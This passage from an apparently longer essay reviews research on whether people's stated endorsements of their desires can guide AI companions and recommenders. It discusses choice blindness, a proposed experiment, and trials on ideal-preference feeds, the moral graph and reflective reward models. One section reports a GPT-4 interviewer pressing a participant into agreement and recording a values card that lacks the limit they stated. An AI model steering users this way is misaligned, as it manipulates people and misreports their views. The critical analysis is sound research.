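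Even a perfectly stable statement of this kind would not be a meta-preference, because it expresses a desire about how AI should behave, though a more considered one than a wish to chat tonight. Such a desire can also conflict with what people enjoy in the moment. In the same sessions, people talked to several models and gave higher ratings to replies that flattered them more. Someone can ask for an honest AI for years while enjoying a flattering one, and we can't tell from the old statement whether they mind. The researchers also didn't randomly assign how much people used AI, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take part again.

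### Defending an answer you never gave

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that a leading question could produce a figure as high as 92 percent. In these experiments, a researcher secretly swaps a person's answer for a different one and asks them to explain it. Many people don't notice the swap and defend a choice they never made.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's written answers to a survey of moral opinions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar result for the kind of choice developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people picked the better of two AI replies, and they noticed only 9 percent of the 200 times their choice was swapped.

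Misleading people about what they chose can also affect what they prefer afterwards. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that earlier studies found people came to like the option they had been tricked into defending, at least for the next few seconds. In *Depolarizing American voters*, researchers gave voters false feedback about their survey answers, and the voters then saw themselves, at least momentarily, as more open to rival candidates. The proposed explanation is that people infer their reasons from the answers they appear to have given.

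Most of these experiments measured opinions, choices and the reasons people gave for them. The voters' view of their own open-mindedness comes closest to a meta-preference, but people can see themselves as open-minded without being glad of it. Still, the results matter for any system that stores people's judgments and reads them back. If the app told Mara that last month she had said she was happy with how she had changed, she might agree and explain why, even if she had never said it. The app would then record a stable meta-preference that it had helped to create.

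Suggestibility has limits, though. In Argentina, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* that swapping people's political answers did not change how they intended to vote, whereas it had in earlier Swedish research. People were also less confident in the swapped answers, even when they had not noticed the swap. Some participants in *Aligning to Illusions* likewise missed a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A person's confidence and reasons may therefore still reflect an opinion that their yes-or-no answer does not. The subject also seems to make a difference, since people missed only 67 percent of swaps in earlier work on moral attitudes, compared with 91 percent for the AI replies. Mara would probably notice a swapped answer about her friends more readily than a swapped choice between two chatbot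 paragraphs.

Answers also vary when nobody interferes with them. *Moral Change or Noise?* asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six cases in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, departed from their usual answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent on difficult cases. Some people gradually came to rely more on whichever factor they thought most important. They might have been working out what they believed or getting tired, and their choices alone couldn't show which.

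These were moral judgments about other people, made over days rather than months. But whether to be glad of an attachment to a machine is also a hard question, with reasons on both sides. If Mara wishes in June that she enjoyed the AI less and no longer wishes this in July, she may have adapted, learned something, or just answered differently that day.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies recorded what people thought of their own desires before and after a randomised adaptation. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial came closest, and one more survey question would have supplied much of the missing data. A fuller experiment could recruit people who don't use AI companions, question them, and then randomly assign them to four groups for three months.

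| Group | What they would do | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Talk to a warm AI every evening | Whether judgments change as feelings and desires do |
| Plain AI | Talk to a formal AI every evening | Whether the warmth matters, or only the habit |
| Informed | Read accurate accounts by people who have used and quit such apps | How much people's judgments change through learning alone |
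| Unexposed | Only answer the surveys | How much answers drift anyway |

The question about meta-preferences would need to make sense even at the start, when nobody has the desire it asks about. The researchers could ask, "Would you be glad to be someone who looks forward to talking to an AI every evening?" They could also offer everyone with an AI a free lock that limited their use for the following month. A person who wants to talk every night but accepts the lock has rejected that desire in practice, and people are less likely to accept a lock out of politeness than to tick a box.

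Let $M$ be a group's average answer to the question about gladness. Write $E$ for the companion group, $U$ for the unexposed group, and 0 and 1 for the start and the end. The effect of the companion on people's judgments is then

$$D_M = (M_{E,1} - M_{E,0}) - (M_{U,1} - M_{U,0}).$$

The same subtraction gives $D_F$ for feelings and $D_W$ for desires. If feelings or desires changed while $D_M$ stayed near zero, meta-preferences could correct them. If people became gladder to have the habit as it grew, the correction would weaken just when it was needed. People might instead become less glad to have it. Some people in the four-week trial came to want the AI more and like it less, so they could have come to resent the habit, in which case their later judgments would be the better ones to use.

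The unexposed group is essential because people sometimes give the wrong answer by mistake. Suppose 30 out of 100 people would really not be glad, and everyone has a 10 percent chance of answering wrongly each time. At the start, 34 people say they would not be glad, of whom 27 mean it and 7 don't. Asked again later, only 25 of those 34 give the same answer. A researcher who followed only people who started out with doubts like Mara's would conclude that more than a quarter of them had changed their minds, although nobody had. The same thing would happen in the unexposed group, so comparing the groups would reveal the mistake.

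Since asking for a judgment can create one, half of each group should skip the first survey. The other half should answer again at the end without seeing their earlier answers. The experiment would need usable answers from roughly 360 people in each group compared to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 30 percent in the share who would not be glad. Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people for each version of their model, so a study of this kind is practical, though skipping surveys would somewhat raise the number of people needed.

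Finally, the researchers should take the AI away for a month and ask again. Former colostomy patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, and judgments about an AI companion might also last only as long as the companion does. If the informed group's judgments changed as much as the companion group's, people in Mara's position would seem to be learning something when they accept their evenings with the AI. But if only the companion group's judgments changed, and they reverted once the AI was gone, a system would do better to rely on what Mara wished for before she downloaded the app.

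## What happened when real users were asked what they endorse

Nobody seems to have run that experiment yet, but researchers have asked people what they would rather want, then used the answers to build recommendations, feeds and reward models. Their trials test whether systems that follow these answers serve people better. Some also show, mostly by accident, how much being asked changes people's answers.

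### Articles people would like to want

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring a second-order preference than the studies of AI companions did. It describes an ideal preference as one a person desires to hold. In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles. They rated on a 100-point scale how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. They also said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings from these stated likelihoods.

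In the main experiment, 6,488 new people answered only the questions about reading now and saving for later. Each person was then recommended one of ten further articles, which was either the one the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal predictions picked different articles.

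| | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A value learner that relied on clicks or enjoyment would serve people's actual preferences, while one that relied on whether people said they felt better off would serve their ideals. Nobody in the main experiment had to state their ideals, so being asked about them couldn't have created them.

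The benefit is less certain. The ideal model tended to recommend personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, and someone who thinks they should read about saving money will probably also say that reading about it made them better off. The researchers didn't check whether anyone saved more. Willingness to pay is a somewhat stricter test, but nobody actually had to pay.

People also had to give up little to get articles closer to their ideals. In the training data, the article the ideal model would have picked scored about 15 points higher on the ideal scale than the actual model's choice, and only about 4 points lower on the actual scale. Mara would have to give up more, since she rates the AI three points above her friends on a ten-point scale.

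One result suggests that wants can follow ideals. Among people who had turned down the recommended article and had to read it anyway, those given the ideal recommendation were slightly more willing to read similar articles in future. The type of recommendation made no difference among people who had chosen to read the article. This difference in effect between the two groups was barely statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

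### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to collect values that could guide an AI model for everyone. They ran an early trial with GPT-4, a model much weaker than today's, and 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. The method has four steps:

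1. **Interview.** A GPT-4 chatbot asks what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. If the participant replies with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
2. **Values card.** The chatbot leaves out considerations that are only a means to something else and writes the rest on a short card. One card, "Igniting Curiosity", tells ChatGPT to look for signs of genuine curiosity and chances to guide people towards their passions. The participant can ask for changes, and the software merges cards that express the same value.
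3. **Stories.** GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who used to live by one value and now live by another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
4. **Graph.** If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, for that kind of situation. An algorithm then ranks the values.

A new value is "wiser" here if a person no longer needs the old one, because the new one clarifies what mattered about it or balances it against something else. Participants saw this kind of gain in moving from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity, since both aim at a sense of achievement, but not in moving from curiosity to a healthy family environment, which is a different thing to care about.

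The ranking algorithm is PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages. In its standard form, it gives a value $v$ the score

$$s(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{u \to v}\frac{s(u)}{k(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of values, $k(u)$ is the number of arrows that leave $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. An arrow therefore counts for more if it comes from a value that already scores well.

Suppose users of Mara's app are asked how it should respond when someone complains about a friend. A majority thinks a person became wiser by moving from "take her side" to "help her see both sides", and another majority thinks the same of moving from there to "help her keep the friendship". If each of these moves is drawn as an arrow, the last two values tie, with one incoming arrow each. Under PageRank, "see both sides" scores 1.85 times as high as "take her side", and "keep the friendship" scores 2.57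 times as high as "take her side".

Ranking values by PageRank can raise the position of a value that few people start with. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

The graph is appealing as a corrective for adapted feelings because it combines two of the earlier corrections. People judge whether a change was a good one, as in the endorsed-change test, but they haven't necessarily been through the change themselves.

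### Who wrote the values?

Nearly all participants (97 percent) ended up with a card. The finished graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. Afterwards, 89.1 percent said the process had represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes the 89 percent as endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim, because people can think their value's position is fair and still prefer it to the winner.

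The appendix also contains an interview that shows how a chatbot can press someone into agreement. A participant who had called abortion murder received a card named "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christians, since encouraging other faiths would violate their own. The chatbot answered that the card wouldn't guide its conversations with all users, although the researchers wanted a target for training models that everyone uses. When the participant said no, the chatbot explained again and asked a narrower question. It ended the interview when the participant said "Yes but only with fellow Christians", although the card in the transcript has no such limit.

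The researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway votes. They could test this by showing some participants a story in which the change between the same two values is reversed. If a majority approved of that change as well, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling. The near absence of loops doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4 also helped select which values to compare, and its choices may have been consistent.

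In December 2025, *Full-Stack Alignment*, which all three creators of the moral graph co-wrote with many others, presented the graph as an example of a broader approach it calls "thick models of value". These models record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. A plain preference ranking can't show whether someone scrolls out of addiction or because they value it, or whether their preferences changed through learning or manipulation. A thick model could at least help check whether a new value corrects an omission in the old one. The paper reports no new trial, but it suggests using such models in personal assistants, in markets that pay companies according to how well their customers' lives go, and in AI delegates that negotiate for the public.

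The paper also objects to systems that store values as ordinary text because, after a long conversation with an AI, it is hard to tell which preferences people would have reported on their own and which suggestions they merely accepted. But the cards in the moral graph also come from conversations with an AI. Asking people what they pay attention to may keep out slogans, but not the chatbot's suggestions. The paper leaves open how to distinguish real moral help from subtle manipulation.

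### When reflection changes the standard

One reason to guide people is that they can say which of two things they prefer but often don't know how they reached that preference. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) makes this point and therefore rejects simply replacing behaviour with stated preferences.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had people reflect before a system learned what they valued. In their first study, 21 people at a Canadian university watched a blue agent gather apples in a small grid world where other agents owned some of the orchards. The participants judged whether the blue agent behaved respectfully and explained why. A language model then guessed which features they were using, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their reaction. It also asked about the scene it was most uncertain about.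 A language model given the whole conversation then served as each participant's reward model, judging new behaviour on their behalf.

The reward model matched people's own judgments of new scenes 68 percent of the time, after adjusting for how common each answer was, compared with 59 percent for a version without the reflective conversation. In a second study, where nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, the figures were 65 and 53 percent. But a simple neural network trained on 30 of a person's own decisions reached 79 percent in that study, so conversation helps most when examples are scarce or people disagree widely.

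Reflection may not have revealed what people already thought. Participants judged the test scenes after the conversation, and five of the 21 revised their idea of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Both versions of the system had to predict these later judgments, but only one had access to the conversation that may have shaped them. A fairer test would also have people judge some scenes before they talked to the system.

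*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because people were randomly assigned to an interview. First, 400 people described a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Half then talked to an AI interviewer about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what kinds of post they liked. The other half received written instructions covering similar points and wrote a second description alone. Everyone then rated 20 posts from each of their two feeds.

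Of the interviewed people, 48 percent preferred the new feed and 29 percent preferred the original. The group with written instructions split almost evenly. But interviewed people rated posts in their original feed lower, even though everyone had described that feed before the groups separated. The group with written instructions had 1.36 times the odds of giving those posts a higher rating.

This harsher judgment hid the benefit. The interview's improvements to the feed multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.28, but the interviewed group's stricter ratings divided them by 1.36. Interviewed people therefore rated their improved feeds about the same as people who weren't interviewed rated their original ones. A developer who compared only average satisfaction would conclude that the interviews had not improved the feeds.

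Popowski and colleagues think the interview may have made people reflect more deeply on what they wanted. If so, forty minutes' work produced something like the scale recalibration that health researchers find after surgery. Or perhaps the original posts only looked worse in comparison with a better feed. Either way, people changed while the system was questioning them.

### Feeds that keep asking

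Ordinary feeds keep learning from what people watch, so an aim someone states once can soon lose its influence. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that repeatedly asks people which kinds of YouTube Shorts videos they want to see more of or avoid. It also suggests preferences. For example, if someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to steer the feed away from games. It then simulates viewing behaviour to redirect YouTube's algorithm, and adds or removes some videos directly.

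Fifteen people from a university took part for ten days, eight using Compass and seven using a version that left them to take the initiative. Videos that matched what people wanted more of made up 49.3 percent of the Compass group's feeds and 20.3 percent of the other group's. But Barua and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups for videos people wanted to avoid. This result is the most relevant to Mara, who wants to be drawn less to something she enjoys. Participants mostly named topics and rarely mentioned compulsive use.

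The group without prompts made only one refinement to their preferences in total, and one member forgot the system existed. Members of the Compass group averaged 11.5 refinements each. So people may not update their stated aims unless something reminds them, but the reminders can also influence those aims. Of the Compass group's 80 preferences, 18 came from inside the feed. The group also rejected fewer prompts over time. Barua and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions improved, but people may also have got used to accepting them.

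*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that some young adults couldn't recognise which content matched their stated preferences, and recommended that the system guide them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested whether people could tell their usual Twitter/X feed from a version reordered by a single value. This test is useful, but people can recognise a feed built on a value without endorsing it.

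*CTRL-Rec* (2025) combines typed requests with signals of engagement, on the grounds that people will put only a few of their preferences into words. Someone must then decide how much weight to give a request relative to a click. This is the same problem as choosing the multiplier for Mara's enjoyment, and her typed request doesn't settle it.

### How far could asking move Mara?

These trials were not designed to study adaptation, and they differ in how much their participants' feelings might already have adapted.

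| Trial | Had feelings adapted beforehand? | Could the questioner steer people? | Did anyone check again later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khambatta and colleagues | Perhaps, through ordinary feeds | Hardly, in the main experiment | No, one session |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Unknown | Yes, through interviews and stories | Only straight afterwards |
| Blair and colleagues | Unlikely in the apple world | Yes, through suggested features | No, one session |
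| Popowski and colleagues | Perhaps, since all used Twitter/X | Yes, through the interviewer's questions | No, one session |
| Barua and colleagues | Probably, through short-video feeds | Yes, through suggested preferences | No, only during the ten days |

None of these studies measured how people felt before and after an adaptation. People gave the moral graph high approval minutes after the interview, so the result can't show whether they still endorsed their cards a week later. Asking them again would help, but not if they saw their old answers first, as people did in *PRISM-X*.

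None of the trials randomly varied the wording or order of a question about endorsement, so they give only a rough idea of how much the form of a question matters. The nearest evidence on wording comes from a pair of questions in Khambatta and colleagues' training study. Changing "ACTUALLY" to "IDEALLY" raised the average rating of articles picked for people's ideals from 52 to 65 and lowered the average rating of articles picked for their actual preferences from 57 to 50. Because the ratings moved in opposite directions, people were probably reporting two different attitudes and not just giving higher ratings whenever the question said "IDEALLY". Still, the capital letters may have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference.

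There is less evidence on the effect of question order. Khambatta and colleagues shuffled related questions in the main experiment, which stops order from favouring one type of recommendation but doesn't reveal its effect. Popowski and colleagues always asked for the plain description first. Their interview provides the best estimate of how much a conversation can change ratings. If half of someone's ratings were favourable after an interview, and the odds of a favourable rating were 1.36 times as high without one, about 58 percent would be favourable without the interview, a difference of eight percentage points.

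An effect of that size could change the result in Mara's case. Suppose she says she endorses 60 percent of her enjoyment of the AI. Her rating of 7 becomes 4.2, just above the 4 she gives her friends. If a searching conversation lowered her answer by eight percentage points, the 7 would become 3.64, below the 4 for her friends. If she had said 20 or 90 percent, the same drop would not have changed the order.

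A system could therefore use Mara's answer with some confidence when it is far from the break-even point of 57 percent. Near that point, it could have two interviewers question similar users, one suggesting reasons to value the AI's company and the other reasons to value friends. The gap between the two groups' answers a month later would show how much the interviewer still influenced them. Until someone measures that gap, a company that interviews Mara about its own app shouldn't treat an answer near 57 percent as what she endorses.
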